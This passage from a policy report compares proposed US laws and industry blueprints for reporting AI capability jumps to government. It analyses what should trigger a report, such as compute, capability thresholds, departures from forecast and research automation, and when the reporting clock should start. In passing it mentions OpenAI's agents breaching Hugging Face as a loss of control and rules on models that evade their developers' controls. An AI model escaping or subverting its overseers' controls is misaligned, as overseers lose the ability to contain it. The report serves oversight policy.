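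The Secretary could share a report with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and any agency that received it would have to observe the same protections as the Commerce Department. The Secretary would also have to inform ten members of Congress of each report, within 48 hours if it described an imminent or ongoing risk and within 30 days otherwise. The ten are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The bill does not require these members to observe the same protections, although informing them of a report may not require the Secretary to hand it over.

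Under those protections, reports would be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and a developer would not give up its trade secrets or legal privilege by filing. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. However, officials could still use the information to counter a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would also remain liable for anything that others could prove from independent evidence. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million per day of violation.

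"Could materially enable" is a loose test. Any model that writes good code could help a hacker somewhat, so a cautious company might report every new model and an aggressive one might report none. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to issue guidelines, with instructions to describe the categories clearly and avoid unnecessary reports. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the department to decide the hardest question, which is how much help counts as material.

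The department would also decide which models the duty covers. The Secretary cannot designate a model by name if the government does not know it exists, so the rules would have to cover new models automatically. Otherwise the law could miss a capability jump in an unannounced model, which is the case where private notice matters most.

The bill went to committee after Moran introduced it in June 2026 and has not become law.

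### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a much larger bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to that official within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially.

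The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as California's but is broader, because theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified as a loss of control. But none of the four categories covers a capability by itself, so a model could pass all of its developer's cyberattack tests without triggering the 72-hour reporting deadline.

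A capability jump is more likely to appear in the confidential summaries. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They would file every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the Under Secretary agreed to. The same secure system would accept reports on catastrophic risk at any time, so developers could report concerns early but would not have to.

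Some restricted releases would have an earlier deadline. A developer would normally have to publish its risk assessments by the time it deployed a new model. If it gave the model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could postpone publication, but only if it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time that deployment began. This rule suits a limited release such as Project Glasswing, but it would not inform the government about a model that only the developer's own staff use, or one that outsiders receive mainly to evaluate.

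The bill also assigns some reporting to auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". These auditors would report at least every six months on whether the developer was managing catastrophic risk adequately. If an auditor concluded from new information or "emergent model capabilities" that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

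Under the FRONTIER Act, a capability jump could lead to a prompt report, but only after an auditor had learned of it and judged that the developer's precautions were no longer good enough. The developer would have to give the auditor access on request, but would have no express duty to alert the auditor when it got a startling result.

This bill's secrecy protections are weaker than those in Moran's. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and risk summaries, which could add dozens of offices. The bill expressly exempts auditors' material from public-records law but not developers' own filings, which might have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. The bill also does not forbid officials to use a report against the company that filed it. The Secretary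 could suspend a model, even one the developer used only internally, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

Supporters could defend the lack of a capability trigger by arguing that auditors with continuing access are better than developers at recognising danger and less tempted to play it down. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the very largest companies, but smaller developers would have no such auditor. The states could not easily make up for this, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers to report safety incidents or to disclose capabilities that bear on catastrophic risk.

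The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The Institute for Law & AI called the discussion draft that preceded it the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but thought it might not pass soon. Its two sponsors were relatively junior, and neither appeared to have the support of their party's leaders.

### Quarterly filings on AI research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, models its proposed reporting system on US securities law. Listed companies file a Form 10-Q on their finances every quarter and a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, when something important happens in between. ARI would have frontier developers report on AI research automation every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

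The duty would apply to companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Their quarterly filings would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, would only supplement these. Companies would also report how well people oversee the work, including what share of the AI's output a human examines and whether reviewers can intervene before that output feeds into further research.

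ARI gives three reasons for treating AI research differently from other risks. First, faster research could speed up every other dangerous capability and outpace the government's cycle of setting standards and checking compliance. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the rules will be harder to introduce later. Third, people disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate out of control or stall. The evidence that could settle this is in internal deployments, which companies have reasons to keep private.

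The filings would go to a federal regulator, which could be the Commerce Department or several agencies together. Unlike a Form 8-K, which is public, these reports would be confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The public would see company summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, along with a yearly government report combining figures from all developers. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company or send in an accredited auditor.

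Developers would not be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone, or for correcting their own mistakes in good faith. Penalties would apply to knowingly false statements and missing records. The protection is much narrower than a safe harbour, since ARI says that compliance should never shield a company from liability under other laws. The regulator could also tighten a company's reporting duties in response to what it found.

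ARI's proposal is less exact for cyberattack, weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Each developer's published safety framework would have to state the point at which the developer would notify federal authorities. This provision could serve as a capability trigger, but the developer would draft it, subject to federal minimum standards, and the blueprint sets no deadline in days.

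A problem with ARI's approach is that computing power is easier to audit than ideas. A model may use very little computing power to produce one excellent training method, yet speed up research more than thousands of automated experiments would. The blueprint partly allows for this by accepting developers' estimates as a supplement and letting regulators choose the detailed measures, which they could later revise. Even so, auditable numbers may be better for detecting a gradual rise in automation than a sudden discovery.

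ARI intends the blueprint, which is not a bill, to guide legislation. The group returned to the subject in October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework that would give the federal government more information about how AI is used to develop new models. The framework came as a federal task force was shaping how the government deals with developers.

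### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The two companies have also drafted rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint from 2 June 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous behaviour and unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The requirement might not cover incidents with models still in testing, and it would not cover capability findings.

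Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would learn about AI capabilities mainly by testing models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would also share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also examine powerful internal deployments, and CAISI would receive their findings. The blueprint sets no deadline for a company to report a surprising result it gets between assessments.

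The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan depends on measurements and definitions that do not exist. There is no agreed way to evaluate self-improvement, loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities, and OpenAI would have CAISI work out the methods later with the companies it measures. The institute compares the problem of defining "critical safety incident" to a similar problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still has no settled definition of what companies must report four years after Congress passed it.

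OpenAI concedes much of the institute's criticism. It says policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement, asks CAISI to treat the problem as urgent, and would delay compulsory evaluations until the agency is ready. The criticism also applies to Moran's bill, which depends on similar judgments about cyber and weapons capabilities. ARI avoids some of it by using countable measures such as computing power, but as a result its deadline covers only one type of capability. In a later statement on working with Congress, OpenAI repeated its call for "clear incident-reporting rules" and said it expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards.

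Anthropic's draft bill would make outside evaluators responsible for the most urgent reports. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, after the company had shown it to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department.

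Under the draft, a risk could justify blocking a model only if it arises from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and threatens harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. If the evaluators' duty uses the same list, an impressive test result might not trigger it, because a model with a dangerous ability may pose no imminent risk while it sits on a secure server.

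The draft grew out of Anthropic's June policy framework, which covers biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. The framework also contains an incident rule, which would give developers 15 days to tell a government agency about a model that subverted its own controls, according to gentic.news. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, nevertheless says the draft handles automated research and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act does.

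Hashim's main complaint about the evaluators is that they would certify themselves, without a licence or federal standards. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". This matters for reporting because the evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

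Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the discussion draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said the company would revise the section on state law, partly to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators. Better evaluators would make the reports more reliable but not necessarily earlier, because the 72 hours would begin only when an assessment was complete. A long assessment could delay the warning by weeks.

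### Mythos Preview under the five proposals

To compare the proposals' deadlines, suppose that each had been in force on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic began widespread internal use of Mythos Preview, and that the company already had good reason to think the model's hacking ability was dangerous.

| Proposal | Who would report | When the government would hear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Anthropic | By 3 March |
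| FRONTIER Act | Anthropic or its auditor | In the next quarterly summary, possibly late May; sooner if a confidential deployment or an auditor's finding required it |
| ARI blueprint | Anthropic | For hacking, at the point set in its own framework; for a material change in research automation, by 2 March |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI's own testers | Before public release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluator | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment, if the risk was imminent |

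Moran's bill would have given officials more than three weeks' notice before the leak of 26 March and five weeks before the April announcement. OpenAI's plan might have produced no evaluation by then, because in April Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners and did not release it publicly.

ARI's four-day deadline would have applied only if the change in research automation was material, and Anthropic's own estimates left that uncertain. The company credited much of the model's gain to its human researchers, but none of the five proposals clearly requires a developer to report its researchers' discoveries before a model demonstrates the resulting capability. The Secretary of Commerce could add such discoveries to Moran's list by regulation, but would first have to decide how much of the method a company should reveal.

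## What should trigger a report

The wait for a report would be a week under Moran's bill but could be three months under the FRONTIER Act, mostly because their triggers differ. A government could require a report in any of five situations: a training run uses more than a set amount of computing power, a model passes a fixed test of ability, a model does much better than forecast, AI takes over more of the developer's own research, or a senior officer judges a finding material (important enough that officials would want to know).

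| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Every very large training run, before it starts | Gains from better methods, later training or better prompting | Improve models in ways that need less computing power |
| Fixed capability threshold | Dangers somebody has already listed | Skills nobody listed, and surprising gains below the line | Test late or half-heartedly |
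| Departure from forecast | Surprises, including harmless-looking ones | Dangerous skills that arrive on schedule | Forecast very fast progress |
| Change in AI research automation | A rising rate of progress inside the company | Discoveries by human researchers | Pick the measure that moves least |
| Senior officer's judgement | Potentially anything, including a research discovery | Whatever the officer doubts or never hears about | Decide that the finding is not material |

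The officer's judgement is the only one of the five triggers that clearly covers the research advances behind Mythos Preview, but it is also the easiest to avoid.

### Computing power

Training compute is easy to check and leaves little room for dispute, but it measures the resources used to train a model, which are only loosely related to what the model can do.

Researchers measure the first stage of training by its "pretraining loss", which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems.

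Efficiency gains may also make a fixed compute threshold less useful every year, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of each unit of computing power. Compute is therefore a poor trigger for reports, though it is a sensible way to decide which companies a law covers.

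### Fixed capability thresholds

Moran's cyber and weapons categories are thresholds of this kind, and Anthropic once had a voluntary one. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), Anthropic's 2024 safety policy committed it to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Such a rule is attractive because it covers a dangerous skill even if everyone expected it.

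A model's score is difficult to use as a trigger because it depends heavily on who tests the model and how. The best-known general measure is METR's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time.

Suppose a law had required a report on any model with a horizon above three hours. METR (2026) first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 138 minutes, below the threshold. In January 2026 it switched to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and its estimate for the same model rose to 214 minutes, above the threshold. In a separate comparison on the old tasks, changing only the software lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 minutes to 78. Both set-ups were honest attempts to measure the same thing,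 so a developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could choose the one that gave a lower estimate without falsifying anything.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

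Thresholds also become outdated. In February 2026, an AI that could write working attacks on Firefox was startling news. By November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had broken into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3's task was easier because it worked backwards from published fixes that had not yet reached users. Even so, a threshold set at "writes a working browser exploit" would by then have produced many reports containing little news. Officials would have to raise the threshold, and each time they would risk setting it too high to catch something that still mattered.

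### Early warnings below the danger level

Pistillo and Stix, writing at the evaluation company Apollo Research, propose a series of lower thresholds that a model would be expected to cross before reaching a dangerous one. They start from "red lines", levels of risk that are unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would work backwards from each red line to the "precursory capabilities" that lead up to it, then sort these into zones by how close they are to the line. They would report each precursor when they first identified it, before releasing the model.

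The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, such as CAISI. An institute would protect a report more strictly as the capability approached the red line, and could classify it if necessary. Early reports would therefore take little effort, since a weak precursor does not need to be handled like a state secret.

Pistillo and Stix wrote the paper in response to late disclosure. They reviewed voluntary codes from the White House, Canada, the G7 and the OECD and found that none required developers to share capability findings before deployment. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published its system card nearly three months later.

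Carlini's test on open-source projects, which has five levels of severity, shows how the scheme might work. If the red line were the fifth level, complete control of a fully patched target, and the third level were an early-warning threshold, Anthropic would have sent a low-grade notice about Claude Opus 4.6, which reached the third level once.

The early notice would not have given officials much time, because Mythos Preview went straight past the fourth level to the fifth. Precursor thresholds generally give less warning of sudden jumps than of steady progress, because jumps tend to skip levels. They may be more useful as a record of what earlier models could do. An agency that knew the previous model had barely reached the third level would recognise ten successes at the fifth as extraordinary without relying on the developer's word.

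### Departures from forecast

A forecast trigger matches the idea of a capability jump most closely because it compares a result with what people expected. It needs a measure, a forecast and a margin by which the result must exceed the forecast.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, a model that arrives *t* months after the last one should complete tasks 2^(*t*/*D*) times as long. If it completes tasks *m* times as long, it is *D* × log₂(*m*) − *t* months ahead of the trend.

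METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a model released three months after its predecessor should reach 2^(3/7), or about 1.35 times the old level. If it reached four times the old level instead, it arrived 11 months early, because two doublings should take 14 months.

METR's January update gave faster rates for recent years, and they change the answer a great deal.

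| Period used for the forecast | Doubling time | Expected after 3 months | A fourfold gain is early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.35 times | 11 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.62 times | 5.6 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.04 times | 2.8 months |

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. With that doubling time, the same model would be five months early.

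A rule requiring a report on any model that arrives more than six months early would thus apply only under the oldest trend. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would choose the steepest recent trend, because it makes every new model appear on schedule. Even if forecasters act in good faith, refitting the trend after every jump soon makes a series of jumps the expected rate, and the trigger stops working just as progress speeds up. The regulator should choose the baseline and, when it adopts a new one, keep measuring against an old one too.

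A forecast meant to trigger reports has to give an expected value for each month, so that people can tell during the year whether a model is ahead of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a year-end forecast that soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. This result did not contradict the year-end forecast, but Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

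Anthropic had released the previous model, Opus 4.5, two and a half months earlier, and METR's updated estimate for it was 320 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 2.25 times as long. It reached that level nearly six months ahead of the seven-month trend and two and a half months ahead of the 131-day trend.

But METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks and few hard ones remained. On the 131-day trend, the model would be two and a half months late at the low end of that interval and 13 months early at the high end. A rule that used only the central estimate would have ignored this uncertainty. The problem remains, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

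A forecast trigger that treats equal multiples of the time horizon as equal progress will exaggerate some jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. However, ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out when one model is compared with the next, so a forecast trigger should be more reliable than a fixed threshold on the same data, as long as the models being compared face the same tasks.

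### False alarms

Suppose a developer compares 1,200 independent test results a year with its forecasts, and every difference is due to chance. The standard deviation measures the typical size of those differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 2.275 per cent of results will be more than two standard deviations above forecast, and 0.135 per cent more than three.

- With a two-standard-deviation rule, the developer would expect 1,200 × 0.02275, or about 27 false alarms a year.
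- With a three-standard-deviation rule, it would expect 1,200 × 0.00135, or about 1.6.

The stricter rule would miss more real advances. If a model is truly three standard deviations better than forecast, and its measured score contains the usual chance error, the three-standard-deviation rule would trigger a report half the time, compared with 84 per cent of the time for the looser rule.

Requiring a second test does better than either. If a developer reported only when a result beat the forecast by two standard deviations on two separate tests, it would expect about 0.6 false alarms a year and would catch 71 per cent of jumps that size. It would have fewer false alarms and catch more real jumps than under the three-standard-deviation rule. The second test's errors must be independent of the first's, because running the same flawed test again would mostly reproduce the first mistake.

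Real test results are correlated, because tests of the same model share its training, its scaffold and often the forecaster's errors. In the extreme case, all the scores for a model rise and fall together. If the 1,200 results came from 12 such models with 100 tests each, the two-standard-deviation rule would still produce an average of 27 false alarms a year, but they would arrive 100 at a time, and about three years in four would have none. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, the chance of any false alarm in a given year would be less than 2 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the results were independent.

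An official who received a hundred alarms about one model might count them as a hundred pieces of evidence when there was only one. Averaging the test results can make this worse. With 100 independent tests, chance typically moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations, so an average 0.3 standard deviations above forecast would be rare. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.5, chance typically moves the average by about 0.7, and an ordinary model would exceed the forecast by more than 0.3 about a third of the time.

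It makes more sense to apply the trigger to each model than to each test. The developer would combine a model's results into one score and compare how far it missed the forecast with how far earlier models' scores missed theirs. With 12 models a year, a two-standard-deviation rule would produce one false alarm roughly every four years. Officials would also avoid the kind of flood of defensive filings that banks now send as suspicious activity reports.

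The weak point is that a dozen or so scores from earlier models are too few to show how often a very large surprise occurs by chance, and the normal distribution is least reliable at the extremes. Epoch AI's new scoring method partly addresses this by reporting probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A trigger could likewise require a report once there was, say, a 90 per cent chance that a model was at least six months early. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was so wide that it would probably not have triggered a report under this rule.

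### Testing the rules on 2026

All these calculations assume that the forecast is sound and that surprises are due to chance. In 2026 several people argued that the trend itself had changed, but whether the evidence supports them depends on the measure used.

The sharpest change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of one), so a lower number means better prediction. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

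A forecast trigger would have produced a report almost immediately. Three months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.039, which would have taken 21 months at the old rate, so OpenAI would have been 18 months ahead of the old trend. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the old line was nearly flat, so any real improvement would seem years early. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. OpenAI also used only a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

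Loss would also have missed the previous acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which owe much to reinforcement learning, yet OpenAI's loss barely moved. In a separate analysis, however, Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index made from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

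In 2026 the reverse happened. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but Epoch's index and a similar one from METR did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens. Loss would not capture that difference because it scores one token at a time.

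Anthropic's claim of a new trend rests on a third measure, its own combined benchmark score. Epoch's index showed no matching speedup as of August, but in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it, five points above the previous record and higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted. Bogaart and colleagues call this result "just one data point". A trigger tied to Anthropic's score would therefore have required a report in the spring, while one tied to Epoch's index would have required a report in November at the earliest, if at all.

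The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a way to reconcile the two in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a running page of short posts. Each company's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later, in which case its new trend repeats OpenAI's. If so, a forecast for one company and a forecast for the whole industry will differ for the same model. The industry forecast seems the better default for dangerous skills, because officials need to prepare for the best model from any company. A company's own trend is more useful for noticing that the company has changed how it does research.

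Other interpretations are just as ordinary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. For Anthropic, dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the published scores quite well.

None of these explanations is a reason not to report. A model that is far ahead of forecast can attack the same software whether its strength came from AI systems doing research or from a backlog of human ideas. The cause matters for what officials do next, because a company that is catching up will eventually use up its backlog, while AI that speeds up its own development might not slow down. A developer could therefore report the surprise first and explain it later.

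*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that goes further than reporting. Companies would set common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. He adds that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This makes loss the earliest of the warning signs, available before reinforcement learning begins and before anyone tests the finished model for dangerous skills.

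The obvious way to avoid a loss trigger is to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised this as an objection to limits on pretraining. The objection is weaker against a reporting duty, because a company has far less reason to redesign its training to avoid reporting than to avoid having to stop.

### Changes in AI research automation

Every frontier developer already uses AI in its research, so a trigger has to identify a change, and that requires a measure.

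*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible measures into three groups: tests of broad AI capability, benchmarks of specific research skills, and signs of how automation is progressing inside companies. Outsiders can collect much of the data for the first two once a model is public. Only developers can provide the third, and the report finds that existing transparency laws do not focus on it. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop, where participants thought that enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

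The measures available so far do not agree. In a July note, METR (2026) listed several that bear on Anthropic and on developers generally:

- Another survey suggested a twofold gain in productivity, against the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Both sets of researchers urged great caution.
- Anthropic's staff merged eight times as many lines of code, but more code does not mean proportionately more research.
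- Four of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

A rule that required a report at a fivefold gain would apply to the code count but not to either survey. Economists deal with this by converting one measure into another. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. METR also found that maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark, so raw counts can overstate how much work succeeded.

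Benchmark scores may be even further from everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A trigger based on benchmarks would probably go off long before one based on internal tasks.

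Better access does not settle the matter either. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, found a possible doubling of the rate of AI progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are significantly uncertain. Toner and colleagues had warned that new data might not resolve the argument over whether AI progress will take off or level out, because the two camps hold different assumptions about how research works.

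A more practical trigger might be a change in who makes research decisions. Toner and colleagues separate the work of research engineers, such as writing code and monitoring experiments, from that of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and choosing which experiments get computing power. AI already does much of the engineering work. Developers could be required to report when they first let models choose and run experiments without a person's approval, or when they stop checking a category of the models' work. An auditor could look up when each decision was made. IFP similarly proposes specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them.

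That point may not be far off. According to Newsroom America, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on tasks that need scientific judgement, such as designing new evaluations, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But when METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A company could dodge the rule by having someone approve everything without reading it. The auditable figures in ARI's blueprint, such as the share of output that people examine, would help expose that.

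### A senior officer's judgement

No list of tests will catch every important finding, so a law could also require a named officer to report anything material. Executives already judge what is material to investors under securities law. Only this trigger could cover a new training method before its benefits appear in any model, or a skill in a field that nobody thought to test.

But the officer works for the company and has a strong incentive to wait. Even an honest officer will often be unsure, as METR and Anthropic were about research acceleration. If the rule only required companies to report what is "material", confident companies would probably report far less often than nervous ones.

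Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment, and said the aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that withholds a finding for that reason has already decided that the finding could speed up AI development. A law could therefore tighten the rule by presuming that any such finding is material and requiring the officer to record in writing why the company did not report it. Inspectors could review those records later.

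The presumption would cover many ordinary trade secrets, so it would need to be limited to advances above a minimum size, such as those expected to halve the computing power needed for a given result. In its first report, a company could leave out the method and state only that a discovery exists, what it expects the discovery to change, and how soon. That would be enough for officials to decide whether they needed to know more.

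### When the clock should start

A reporting deadline for Anthropic could have started at several points in February 2026: when the company saw early signs of unusual ability in training, when Carlini first broke into widely used systems, or when Graham warned executives. A seven-day deadline has little effect until the law specifies which of these events starts it.

Starting the reporting period at the first result gives the government the most time. It also produces the most false alarms and gives companies a reason to stop testing, which worried Mulani and Whittlestone. Waiting for replication gives officials better information, but the developer decides how quickly to repeat a test, and a difficult evaluation can take weeks. Without a time limit on the second test, a developer could delay its report indefinitely by saying it is still checking. OpenAI's month of silence over the Australian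 Medicare breach shows how easily such delays happen, even when a company isn't trying to hide anything.

Starting the clock when management learns of a result has a different flaw, because staff may withhold awkward results from executives or delay the meeting where executives would hear them. New York's incident rule avoids this by starting the clock once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A capability rule could apply the same standard to the people who run the tests, whether or not they have told their superiors. Unread results need a separate provision, perhaps a duty to review any dangerous-capability test within a few days of its completion.

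The EU's two-week period for giving notice can start even earlier, once a developer learns that a model will meet the condition. A similar rule for capability jumps could use pretraining loss. If the loss implied that the finished model would be far more capable than forecast, the developer could send a provisional warning before it had a working product to test.

Whether developers should replicate a surprising result before reporting it depends partly on whether the law counts test results or models. If any of 1,200 test results a year could trigger a report, a two-standard-deviation rule would produce about 27 mistaken notices a year, and a second test would be well worth the delay. If the law counts models, and there are 12 a year, the same rule would produce about one mistaken notice every four years. At that rate, a developer could file a short notice within perhaps three days of the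 first result, then confirm or withdraw it within two weeks. The law should treat all saved versions of a model as a single case, because otherwise frequent testing during training would give each version another chance to trigger a mistaken notice.

The reporting deadline needs a separate starting point for skills that emerge after release, because someone other than the developer may find them first. If an outside researcher or a customer finds that a new scaffold makes an old model much more dangerous, the deadline could run from the day the developer receives a credible account of it. The developer would then have to reproduce the finding, but because attackers may already be using the model, the developer would have less reason to wait for a second test before warning anyone.

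## How bank supervisors receive and protect bad news

Before a developer reports a surprising result, it will want to know who will read the report and whether they will keep it private. Bank supervisors have long dealt with the same concern, because news that a bank is weak can be enough to make it fail.

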